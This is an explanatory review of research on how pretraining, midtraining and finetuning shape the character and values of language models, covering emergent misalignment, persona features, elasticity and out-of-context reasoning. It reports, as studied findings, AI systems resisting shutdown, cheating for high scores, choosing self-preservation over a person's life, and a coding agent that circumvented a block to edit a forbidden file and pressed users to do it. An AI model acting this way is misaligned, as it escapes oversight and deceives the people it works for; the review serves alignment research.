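Adding v to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken it. This is called steering.

Wang and colleagues used a different method that does not require choosing the traits in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. It found 2.1 million features in GPT-4o. The researchers took the 1,000 or so whose activation had increased most after training on bad advice, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. Marks and colleagues point out that the same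 feature is active on pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters.

Two other observations support the idea that finetuning had selected something already there. The written reasoning of some o3-mini models rewarded for bad advice included references to playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona". Also, about 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. If finetuning had built a malicious assistant from nothing, undoing it would probably have taken more examples.

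In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search on four openly available models. Finetuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, while finetuning on good advice in the same fields produced at most 0.4%. One feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B, normally active when users try to unlock an "evil" mode, raised misalignment to 62% without any finetuning on harmful advice.

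The researchers chose about 30 features per model because their descriptions sounded relevant, which could make characters look more important than they are. Most of the features with the largest shifts had no obvious connection with alignment, and only a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment. But features drawn at random from those with the largest shifts caused almost no misalignment. The highest rate of coherent misalignment for each random feature averaged 0.2% or less in the three models the researchers report, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features.

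The developers have not disclosed what the models trained on, so Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that could have produced these features. The documents that activated the features most were full of villains, domination and harmful plans. Finetuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but finetuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did.

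This result bears on what a model learns from harmful text. A story about a tyrant shows how tyrants behave, so it can add to a model's range of characters, but it gives no reason to think that the assistant is a tyrant, as a tyrannical answer in the assistant's own voice would. On this reading, text about villains makes the character available, and some other kind of text has to select it. The documents about bad AIs that Tice and colleagues used late in training may have worked because they described AIs, and the assistant is supposed to be an AI. Vetter and colleagues leave open a more mundane possibility, that wording produced by a model has more effect than wording produced by people.

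### When persona directions form

If post-training selects from existing characters, the directions for those characters should be present well before post-training begins. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four traits in 17 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 saved during pretraining. A base model does not reliably follow instructions to be evil, so they had it continue passages about a character named Alex, who either meant harm or did not. In one passage, Alex had found a neighbour's lost wallet.

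Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed even earlier, because the method fails until a model can write coherent text. The traits developed at different speeds. Evil was near full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished assistant. Apertus-8B, a multilingual model trained on different data, showed a qualitatively similar pattern.

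The directions changed during training, though. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions would score near 0. A trait such as evil is also narrower than a whole character, which has opinions and a style. The experiment shows that a model can represent malice very early in training and that post-training does not replace the representation. It does not establish how much of an assistant's ordinary behaviour comes from choosing among such traits.

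Stages of post-training also seem to have different effects. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that preference training did most to suppress evil and sycophancy. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied a different kind of persona, assigned by the prompt, such as a person with a high tolerance for risk. They measured how much each assigned trait changed a model's answers before and after training. Preference training mostly scaled all these changes up or down together. Supervised finetuning altered them unevenly, and in Olmo 3 it strengthened most of them but weakened the effect of gender. Finetuning therefore probably does more than select an existing character.

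### Writing a character into pretraining

A developer who accepts this view might try to add a suitable character to the pretraining text. Minder and colleagues tried this with a method called Synthetic Persona Pretraining, inserting first-person comments from the character into about a tenth of their documents. Half of the chosen text was harmful according to a safety classifier, and the other half was a random sample of harmless text. The comments averaged 53 tokens, so they made up only about 0.55% of the training text. The same special token introduced each comment and, later, the assistant's replies in chat.

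The researchers call the last step persona binding. They finetuned every model on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answered in the voice of the comments, so that the model would treat the assistant and the commentator as the same character. When they used the original answers from public datasets instead, the models that had seen the comments from the start lost most of their advantage over the others on dilemmas about AI. A character that exists only in the pretraining text thus seems to have little influence until later training connects it with the assistant.

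With binding, the 3-billion-parameter models given the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, as inferred from their choices in the dilemmas. All the other models, including one given the comments only in midtraining, ranked learning and creativity highest. Raising the share of safety examples in the finetuning data from 0% to 60% made little difference to the choices.

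Another test removed every finetuning example that cited a particular article of the written values. A model given the comments from the start still cited that article, at 21% of its usual rate averaged over five articles. This shows that material seen only in pretraining can appear in the assistant's replies, though citing an article is closer to reciting a norm than to acting on it.

Who was speaking in the comments also mattered. In smaller models, training on comments rewritten in the third person barely improved scores on a test of how well the model follows the written values, but slightly improved resistance to jailbreaks. Because these comments conveyed similar judgments to the originals, this favours the idea that the model was learning a character. The evidence is thin because the researchers tested these variants only at 1.7 billion parameters and with one random seed.

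Minder and colleagues also removed the direction in the activations that governs refusal. All the models became easy to jailbreak, but those given the comments early still made the safest choices in dilemmas, so the values do not seem to be a by-product of refusing. They conclude from results like these that post-training decides which persona the assistant becomes but can't add values the model did not learn in pretraining. That conclusion goes too far, because their post-training used only supervised finetuning, without the reinforcement learning that developers now use heavily, and they acknowledge that the binding might not survive it.

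### Explanations without characters

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, list two alternatives from recent work to the character explanation of why narrow training has broad effects. One, which they attribute to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), is ordinary learning that depends on the data. Training on any answers also makes similar answers more likely, and harmful answers about cars and about politics may have more in common than is obvious to people. Harmful questions and answers caused misalignment but harmful stories did not, and this finding fits the ordinary-learning explanation at least as well as the character one.

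The other alternative explanation is based on the geometry of representations. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and strengthening one partly strengthens its neighbours. Vetter and colleagues cite Minegishi and colleagues (2026), who found that finetuning data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment when its features lie close to toxic ones. If so, training on bad medical advice could make a model malicious because two directions happen to be near each other. This is compatible with the persona view if the directions are close because pretraining text associates bad advice with malice. But overlapping directions could also produce side effects that make no sense as traits of one person.

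Subliminal learning looks like such a case. A model with some trait writes data that does not mention the trait, and another model trained on that data acquires the trait. For example, sequences of numbers have passed on a preference for a certain animal. It is hard to imagine a character who would write those particular numbers because they liked that animal. Some side effects therefore probably need an explanation other than persona selection, even if emergent misalignment does not.

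The assistant's character may also not account for everything a trained model does. *The Persona Selection Model* reports an experiment in which the user says that a coin flip will decide the model's task. If it lands heads, the model will work out a probability with dice, and if it lands tails, it will write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result, and the model has to continue the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model usually gave heads and tails about the same probability.

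The Assistant was not speaking, so its preferences had affected text outside its role. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, but they also consider that the model itself may have acquired preferences. They are unsure how complete their account is, and they expect that much more post-training could produce goals that belong to no character.

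### Predicting side effects

A good theory of how models generalise should let researchers predict the effects of training data before using it. This would be useful in practice. For example, Anthropic discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that data meant to teach business skills had made the model less honest. Ye and colleagues, from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, set out to collect enough examples to test such predictions.

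Researchers wrote programs that searched for small datasets, typically of about 150 questions and answers, that look like normal training data but cause one of eight unrelated behaviours. These included resisting shutdown, threatening the user, encouraging drunk driving and answering as if in the nineteenth century. The search finetuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each candidate dataset and measured the result. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still increased the intended behaviour when a stronger model judged the answers. One dataset consisted of everyday questions and ordinary replies, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

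The researchers then showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets caused several, so a random guess would be right half the time. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time on the same datasets.

Both figures overstate the predictors' skill, because about two thirds of the datasets increased resistance to shutdown. Anyone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 67% and beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave this answer when it missed the behaviour that the search had aimed for. If only the intended behaviour counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%. Chance would give 12.5%.

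The persona view does not easily explain these results. Marks and colleagues recommend asking what sort of character would give the answers in the training data, and experts who read the data should be able to do that. However, the search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to guess, and nobody told the experts to think about characters. A model may also associate traits in ways that people do not notice, which would explain why another language model predicted the effects better than the experts did. But with this defence, almost any side effect could count as a change of character after the fact.

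Ye and colleagues suspect that the most common side effect arose because finetuning made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously met with disclaimers and stock refusals. That would be a much smaller change than taking on a character that fears being switched off, but the two could look the same in a test that examines only the answers.

The effects seem to extend beyond one model. Ye and colleagues finetuned five other models from two families on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets raised the intended behaviour in all five. Among the datasets whose effects none of the AI judges had guessed, 53% did so. Models that learned from similar web text might transfer these effects because they share a set of characters, but they could equally share the overlaps between directions that the geometric explanation relies on. Some datasets failed to reproduce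 their effect when the researchers trained the same model on them again, and Betley and colleagues had seen similar instability in their work on weird generalisation.

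## The view that later training decides, and the tests of what survives it

Both views above give pretraining text a lasting role in how an assistant behaves. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in 2025 that this role is small. Some readers had complained that the group's scenario, in which an AI develops goals its makers did not intend, might be self-fulfilling. The group replied that post-training, whether it teaches a model values or problem-solving, matters much more than anything in the pretraining text.

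The group pointed to Anthropic's Claude 4, which behaves far more like the helpful assistant its developer trained than like the Terminator. Claude also seems to share Anthropic's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most people who write on the web care less about. Even its faults seem to come from later training. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was more plausibly rewarded by accident in post-training than learned from stories about robots.

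Reinforcement learning on hard problems could also produce bad behaviour independently of fiction. The group's example is a coding agent on the software platform Replit that edited a critical file against its instructions. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the edit. An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks may learn to treat a prohibition as another obstacle. The group expected this kind of training to grow from 1–10% of computing power to 50% by 2026. It also expected the training's influence on values to grow, though it knew of no formal argument connecting the two.

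Claude's good behaviour in ordinary conversations is weak evidence of how it would behave in situations that post-training did not cover. One reader of the post suggested that a model in such a situation falls back on the characters it learned in pretraining, and that chatbots that encourage users' delusions are behaving like flatterers in literature, such as Iago. But rewarding chatbots for agreeing with users would also explain this behaviour.

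A better test is a 2025 Anthropic experiment, which the group discusses. Hu and colleagues trained Claude on invented articles reporting that Claude constantly cheats to get high scores, and it then cheated more than a version trained on articles reporting the opposite. Training that addressed the model's behaviour removed almost all of the difference, while training that rewarded only the format of its answers left some of it. A slight, unexplained increase also remained in one of the other conditions. The group concludes that a prophecy is self-fulfilling only if it is very prominent in training and developers do little to counteract it.

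### Why finetuned behaviour may spring back

A little more finetuning often undoes the effects of later training, which should be hard to undo if later training settles how a model behaves. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the term elasticity for a model's tendency to return towards its pretraining behaviour when trained further. They divide it into resistance, which makes a pretrained model's behaviour hard to change, and rebound, which makes a model return faster the more finetuning has changed its behaviour.

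Their explanation starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A model that gives the next token a probability p can encode that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a text that it predicts well takes up little space. Now suppose a model has to compress a large pretraining dataset and a small finetuning dataset, and someone adds a little data of a third kind. The model's limited capacity has to cover all three. Compressing the large dataset badly would cost the most bits in total, so the small one loses out. Ji and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that

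(rate at which the fit to finetuning data worsens) / (rate at which the fit to pretraining data worsens) ≈ (size of pretraining data) / (size of finetuning data)

where ≈ means equal up to a constant factor. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, with its ratio of about 120 to 1, the fit to the finetuning data should worsen roughly 120 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the weaker spring stretches more.

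The proof treats the model as if it had trained on all the data pooled together, so the order of the data makes no difference. Real training is sequential, and recent data usually has a disproportionately large influence. The result also depends on an assumption about the statistical distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues call the main theoretical limitation.

To test resistance, the researchers finetuned three Llama models and saved each at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the difference ranged from substantial (0.23 against 0.32) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). Loss also depends on how varied the answers are, so the later versions' answers may just have been harder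 to predict.

In the rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues finetuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers were safer before the unsafe finetuning, but their safety scores then fell faster and ended lower. They found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining, and it levelled off after the first few hundred examples. But the second round of finetuning taught unsafe behaviour directly, so the experiment can't fully separate a return to pretraining behaviour from ordinary learning of the new examples.

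A model also doesn't return exactly to where it started. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on positive film reviews and then reversed the training until their behaviour scored the same as before. The models still assigned the original reviews a higher probability than a model that had never trained on them did. The average log-probability per token was −3.000 for the model without this earlier training, −2.893 for the one given 128 steps of training on the reviews and −2.874 for the one given 1,024. Models with more of this earlier training also relearned the behaviour faster. A pull towards pretraining does not by itself explain these remaining effects.

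Even harmless finetuning can remove a trained behaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter model that Anthropic researchers had trained to care less about its own survival. They found that further training on ordinary instructions could erase this behaviour and leave the model's abilities intact. The behaviour lasted better in a version that had also been trained on documents about the underlying philosophy before finetuning, though this comparison is based on a single training run. Mixing ordinary instructions into the finetuning from the start preserved both the behaviour and the abilities, while adding them afterwards weakened the behaviour.

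### When the safety text arrives

The spring analogy doesn't account for timing, but several experiments suggest that timing affects how much survives later training. The studies by Tice and colleagues and by Minder and colleagues had conflicting results on how well text added late in training works, but neither focused mainly on how later training erodes its effects.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One model received safety material from the start. The others began on harmless text; some received the safety material after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and some never did. The material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

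Starting after 20% or 60% produced the safest models under ordinary text generation, both before and after instruction tuning. When the researchers then finetuned the models on school mathematics problems, starting after 20% worked best. They suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow cues about safety.

The best time to introduce safety material also depended on how the model generated its answers. In some versions, a special token marked harmful passages in the training text, and a search procedure discarded draft answers that seemed likely to lead to that token. This worked best when the markers were present from the start of training. Models that started earlier also saw more safety material in total, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of timing. But more material did not consistently make a model safer, so quantity can't be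 the whole explanation.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied the last text a model is trained on before finetuning. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. All six copies then had the same finetuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same preference training, which rewarded helpfulness and was unrelated to safety.

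After finetuning, the copy trained on safety text and the copy trained on ordinary web text were about equally good at refusing, following instructions and answering knowledge questions. Preference training then reduced the web copy's refusals of harmful requests by 32 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24. The gap was larger when reinforcement learning was used to teach the copies to find greatest common divisors. Both learned the task equally well, but refusals fell by 17 points in the web copy and 6 in the safety copy.

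In another comparison, two copies of a model were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The copy trained on the safety text last kept more of its refusals. Its refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests fell by 3, 25 and 35 points, while the other copy's fell by 13, 44 and 51. This is hard to reconcile with the elasticity proof, which pools the training data and so would make the two copies identical.

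The content of the text also mattered. The text that helped contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. Another copy of the model was trained on prose about how AI systems should behave, drawn partly from OpenAI's published rules for its models and from debates about alignment. That prose contained more explicit refusal language but gave no consistent protection. General discussion of good conduct may therefore do little to preserve a behaviour, even when worked examples help.

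The surviving effect was also cruder than a norm against causing harm. The safety copy refused more harmless requests too, and a separate classifier found at best a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The effect shrank as the text became a smaller part of the model's training. It was 9 points when the 500 million tokens followed 49 billion others, 3 points after 504 billion, and about half a point after 4 trillion. A developer might restore it by using more text, since Olmo 3's midtraining stage is well over 1% of the size of its pretraining, but nobody in this study tried that at full scale.

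Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about timing. They mixed some of the data for a later training stage into the pretraining of models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models then trained on texts about music until they stopped improving, and afterwards on texts about chemistry. Early exposure made almost no difference to how well the models predicted the music texts before the chemistry training, but they forgot less about those texts during it.

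These models saw the music texts again in a dedicated stage just before training on chemistry, whereas Lu and colleagues' safety-first copy went straight from safety text to web text. When Feng and colleagues held the total amount of music text fixed, models retained more of what they had learned from it if it was split between pretraining and the later stage than if it was all in the later stage. The two studies are compatible if early exposure makes a skill durable and late exposure makes it available. But Feng and colleagues measured how well models predicted text, and a model may still be good at predicting texts about honesty after it has stopped acting honestly.

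### A charter against a profit motive

Midtraining documents come late, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that this should help their effects last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (September 2026), tested how well a motive taught this way survives later training. They used Google's Gemma 3 models and GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with about 110 billion parameters, and between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of midtraining.

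The model acts as a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented sea. Some models are trained on documents about clerks who follow the Qalvori Charter. A crew qualifies under the charter if it has enough skill, holds any required specialty and has made fewer than three voyages that week. The qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year has priority, and three further rules break ties. Cost is not a factor in the charter. Other models are trained on documents about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew, and control models are trained only on unrelated text.

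All the models then had brief instruction tuning and trained on 8,192 assignments. In the ambiguous version, the charter and the profit motive always picked the same crew. One example offers five crews for a voyage of difficulty 4 that needs three sailors for five days. Only Kest qualifies, with a skill of 5, because the other crews have 2 or 3. Kest is also the cheapest at 405 coins (40 to set out, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for its specialty), while the next cheapest crew costs 510. The answer "Kest" is therefore correct under either motive, and the example doesn't show which one is the reason for the choice.

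The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the two motives conflicted. They also repeated the finetuning after replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk clearly acted on one motive and against the other. The table shows how often each model chose the charter's crew, as a percentage.

| Model and midtraining tokens | Midtraining documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
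|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million | Charter | 90 | 13 | 92 |
| | Unrelated | 37 | 5 | 77 |
| | Profit | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 1 billion | Charter | 89 | 17 | 94 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190 million | Charter | 75 | 5 | 91 |
| | Unrelated | 43 | 10 | 85 |
| | Profit | 12 | 3 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 million | Charter | 65 | 9 | 88 |
| | Unrelated | 22 | 8 | 65 |
| | Profit | 12 | 3 | 67 |

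When finetuning used only ambiguous examples, the midtraining documents largely determined which motive a model acted on. This is a success for midtraining, because the finetuning data favoured neither motive. But 164 conflicting examples, totalling fewer than 200,000 tokens, cut the rate at which GLM followed the charter from 90% to 13%. The rate was still only 17% when midtraining was increased to a billion tokens. In Gemma 3 27B, the model midtrained on documents about the charter ended up following it slightly less often than the control.

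The small number of examples is less surprising on the persona view, because each one is treated as evidence about who the assistant is. The 8,028 ambiguous examples fit both motives equally, so they don't change the odds. If the odds start at 9 to 1 for the charter and each conflicting example is ten times as likely from a clerk who wants profit, two examples lower the probability of the charter motive to about 8%. On this reading, the midtrained motive was a starting assumption, and 164 examples that all favour the other motive would overturn almost any starting assumption.

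This explanation works less well for another mixture, in which 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. The evidence was balanced, so the starting assumption should have decided the outcome, yet most of the benefit of midtraining disappeared. The models may have learned that clerks choose by either motive.

Baines and colleagues also varied the price of following the charter, which helps show whether the model had learned a norm. After ambiguous finetuning, the charter-trained model kept choosing the charter's crew as that crew became more expensive, so midtraining had produced something like a norm. When the finetuning included the 2% of profit examples, the model with the same midtraining abandoned the charter's crew more often as the price rose. This finetuning had turned the norm into a preference that the model weighed against price.

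In conversation, the two versions of the charter-trained GLM were hard to tell apart, although one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. They gave nearly the same answers when the researchers quizzed them on the rules, asked how they would choose a crew, and gave them everyday choices between keeping a rule and making money. In a separate test on Gemma 3 27B, telling the model to act as an AI dispatcher or to follow the charter, mentioned only by name, made little difference. Listing the rules in full was the only reminder that made much difference.

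### Rules that finetuning never showed

Developers can't demonstrate every good action, so they would like midtraining to get a model that has practised some rules to also follow those it has only read about. Baines and colleagues tested this under favourable conditions. Every finetuning example followed the charter, but two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew never affected the answer. These were the limit of three voyages a week and a tie-break that favours crews whose voyages had been deferred.

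All the models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, including those not trained on documents about the charter. On the other two rules, charter midtraining raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The documents taught the models something that finetuning had not, but even GLM's 53% is too low to say that it learned these two rules.

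About half the documents contained worked examples. When the researchers replaced those for the two undemonstrated rules with an equal amount of description, the gain from midtraining shrank in both models, by reported factors of 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma. They also removed every worked example from the midtraining of Gemma 3 12B and again used ambiguous finetuning. The model then followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% for the usual documents and 22% for the control. Description alone had an effect, but most of the gain depended on the worked examples.

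A second invented setting gave a more worrying result. The models read about "Python 4", a fictional version of the programming language, and were then finetuned on code that used four of its eight unusual rules. After this finetuning, they used the other four less often. GLM applied those four 75% of the time before the finetuning and 50% after the longest version of it. In Gemma 4 12B the rate fell from 48% to 9%. Training a model to follow part of a code of conduct may therefore weaken its adherence to the rest, perhaps because the model learns that the task requires only the demonstrated rules.

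### Reinforcement learning

AI Futures Project's argument is mostly about reinforcement learning, but the dispatch results so far all come from supervised finetuning. To test reinforcement learning, Baines and colleagues needed a model that could already reason well, so they midtrained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on the charter, then added the resulting change in its parameters to Google's post-trained version.

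After supervised finetuning on ambiguous examples, this model was ahead of its control in following the charter, by 34 points in the study's main account and by 20 in its full results. Reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task, without written reasoning, reduced the lead to 8 points, and both models came to favour profit. The reward did not distinguish between following the charter and seeking profit. Comparing prices may have been easier for the models than working through the charter, and the reward may have strengthened whichever method first produced correct answers.

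When the model could reason in writing, midtraining gave it a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one after it. In its reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes in phrases it had seen only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them.

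OpenAI tested whether the effects of Tice and colleagues' documents persist through a more realistic training pipeline, using a model the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number of tokens about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. It then gave all three supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

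The copies still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions like those used to create the documents, but on average they did not in tasks where they acted as agents. Outside the multiple-choice questions, further reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the documents had.

That supports the claim that later training dominates, but not AI Futures Project's account of what models learn from it. Behaviour in conversation improved during reinforcement learning on every test except one about blackmail, even though the training rewarded only correct answers to technical problems. Learning to solve problems does not seem to make a model ruthless by default, at least at this scale and in conversation.

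### How the opposing results can both be true

Elasticity suggests that finetuning is a thin layer over pretraining, while the dispatch experiment suggests that a handful of finetuning examples can override a motive taught beforehand. The difference in scale explains much of this conflict. Even a billion tokens of midtraining is tiny beside the trillions used to pretrain a large model, so the charter training was also a thin layer. The control version of GLM, which was not trained on text about either motive, already chose profit more often than the charter, so examples that favoured profit reinforced an existing tendency.

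If that is right, the profit motive should have been harder to train away, as it was in GLM. The profit-trained GLM chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after ambiguous finetuning, and still did so 46% of the time after finetuning in which 2% of the examples favoured the charter. But the rate for the profit-trained Gemma 3 27B fell from 84% to 17%, so this explanation holds for only some of the results.

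Baines and colleagues invented the setting so that pretraining could not supply the answer. This makes the experiment clean, but it also means that nothing else the models had read supported the charter. Norms against lying or killing, by contrast, appear throughout the pretraining text, in examples as well as rules. The study's attempt to reproduce earlier work by Anthropic is closer to that case, because it tested whether an AI would protect itself by letting someone die or by copying itself elsewhere. When 2% of the finetuning examples opposed the intended values, one model misbehaved 31% of the time with midtraining and 65% without it. This advantage shrank as the share of opposing examples grew.

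Post-training in the dispatch experiment was also light. The instruction tuning used only 100 million tokens, and most of the experiments used no reinforcement learning. More extensive post-training might erase the charter more thoroughly, as OpenAI's results suggest, or reinforce it if the examples consistently agreed with the documents. Anthropic reports that midtraining combined with matching finetuning beat finetuning alone with anywhere from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, and that in other experiments the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning.

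Most of the dispatch results also come from one training run per condition, in one kind of task. The examples that overturned the charter had the same format as the test, so they probably had more effect than stray bad examples would in a large, varied dataset.

Real finetuning data does contain such examples, though. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on thousands of answers that end in complete lists of genuine references. These answers fit a motive to cite only works that exist and a motive to always give users as many references as they ask for equally well. If 2% of the lists contain invented titles that nobody checked, only those lists distinguish the two motives, and they favour the second. They could be enough to make the assistant cite three nonexistent works on slate-roof mosses, unless the practice of citing real works, which pretraining demonstrates in hundreds of billions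 of tokens of academic papers, is harder to displace than a charter about ships.

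## Whether a description alone can change behaviour

A description alone can change what a model does. Baines and colleagues' documents about the Qalvori Charter had a modest effect on behaviour even without worked examples. Experiments since 2023 have tested how strong such effects can be and when they fail.

Researchers call the underlying ability out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text a model can see as it answers. For example, suppose a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If it writes "1989" and then names that year's winner, it is reasoning in context. If it immediately answers "Camilo José Cela", it must have combined the two facts inside the network,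 either while answering or during training.

Following a rule from the training text takes a model more steps than following one in the prompt. A library's chatbot whose instructions forbid invented references only has to follow the text in its prompt. If the only warnings were in editorials in its pretraining data, it has to recall a warning, recognise that it applies and act on it, without writing out any of these steps.

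### The chatbot that answers in German

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) finetuned base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. For example, they described Pangolin as answering in German, Aardvark as giving a country's international calling code, and Albatross as answering incorrectly. No document included an example of any of the chatbots' responses.

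The researchers then gave the model an English prompt stating that Pangolin had been asked "What's the weather like?" and left the reply blank. A correct reply would be "Es ist sonnig." To produce it, the model has to retrieve the description of Pangolin from its training and apply it by replying in German, which the prompt never mentions.

The researchers first finetuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 copies of each description. The model gave the right kind of answer at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before finetuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the grading. When they instead used 300 different wordings of each description, written by ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%.

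*Physics of Language Models* (2023) helps explain why the wording had to vary. A model trained on invented biographies could predict the facts in them with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then taught it to answer questions about half of the people, but it could answer almost none about the other half. Varying the wording of each biography improved its answers. If a sentence never changes, a model can predict it by learning the string of words. When the wording varies, only the link between the name and the fact stays the same, so learning that link probably becomes the best way to reduce the loss.

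Larger models were more accurate. In a version of the experiment that added demonstrations by three other chatbots, average accuracy was 10% in the smallest GPT-3 model, 14% in the next smallest, 29% in the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 37% in the largest. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. The table shows the largest model's scores.

| Chatbot | Described behaviour | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
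| Quokka | Always says "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100 |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 70 |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60 |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in the input | 10 |
| Narwhal | States the sentiment of the input | 10 |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0 |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0 |

Pangolin, the study's best-known example, failed completely with this prompt, though it worked with some other prompts. The behaviour closest to misconduct, giving wrong answers, also failed. Even the smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions almost perfectly when asked, so forgetting does not explain these failures.

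A harder version required two steps. The model read that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, but the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model scored 9%. With one wording of the prompt, however, GPT-3 models answered most questions in German, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the document about Latent with the one describing Pangolin. These results are from 2023 models. Evans calls recent posts by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt a notable update on earlier work about multi-step reasoning.

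Artificial finetuning data also differs from pretraining data, in which the relevant documents are a tiny fraction. When Berglund and colleagues mixed the descriptions with ordinary web text, accuracy fell only modestly, even when web text made up 80% of the data. Even then, the descriptions made up a far larger share of the data than any description does of the web.

### Descriptions against demonstrations

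Nothing in the Pangolin data contradicted the descriptions, but real text often describes one kind of conduct and demonstrates another. Meinke and Evans (2023) tested this kind of conflict in *Tell, Don't Show*. They finetuned Llama 2 7B Chat on examples in which an assistant refused every question about a body part, such as an infected ear, and answered every question about an object, such as a broken chair. They also included statements about how the assistant should treat body parts and objects that were missing from the examples, and worded each statement in many ways. Some of these statements called for advice about a body part, which conflicted with the pattern of refusals in the examples.

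The refusals always began with "Sorry" and the helpful answers with "Sure", so the researchers could measure the effect of the descriptions as a change in log-odds:

effect = log[p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] with descriptions − log[p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] without them

Meinke and Evans measured how much descriptions changed the log-odds of giving advice, reversing the sign of the change when a description called for refusal. On average, descriptions moved the log-odds by 0.58 in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94). This multiplies the odds by e^0.58, or about 1.8, so a 1% chance of giving advice would become about 1.8%. Meinke and Evans give 3%, which would require a shift of about 1.1. They conclude that an effect this weak would have little practical consequence.

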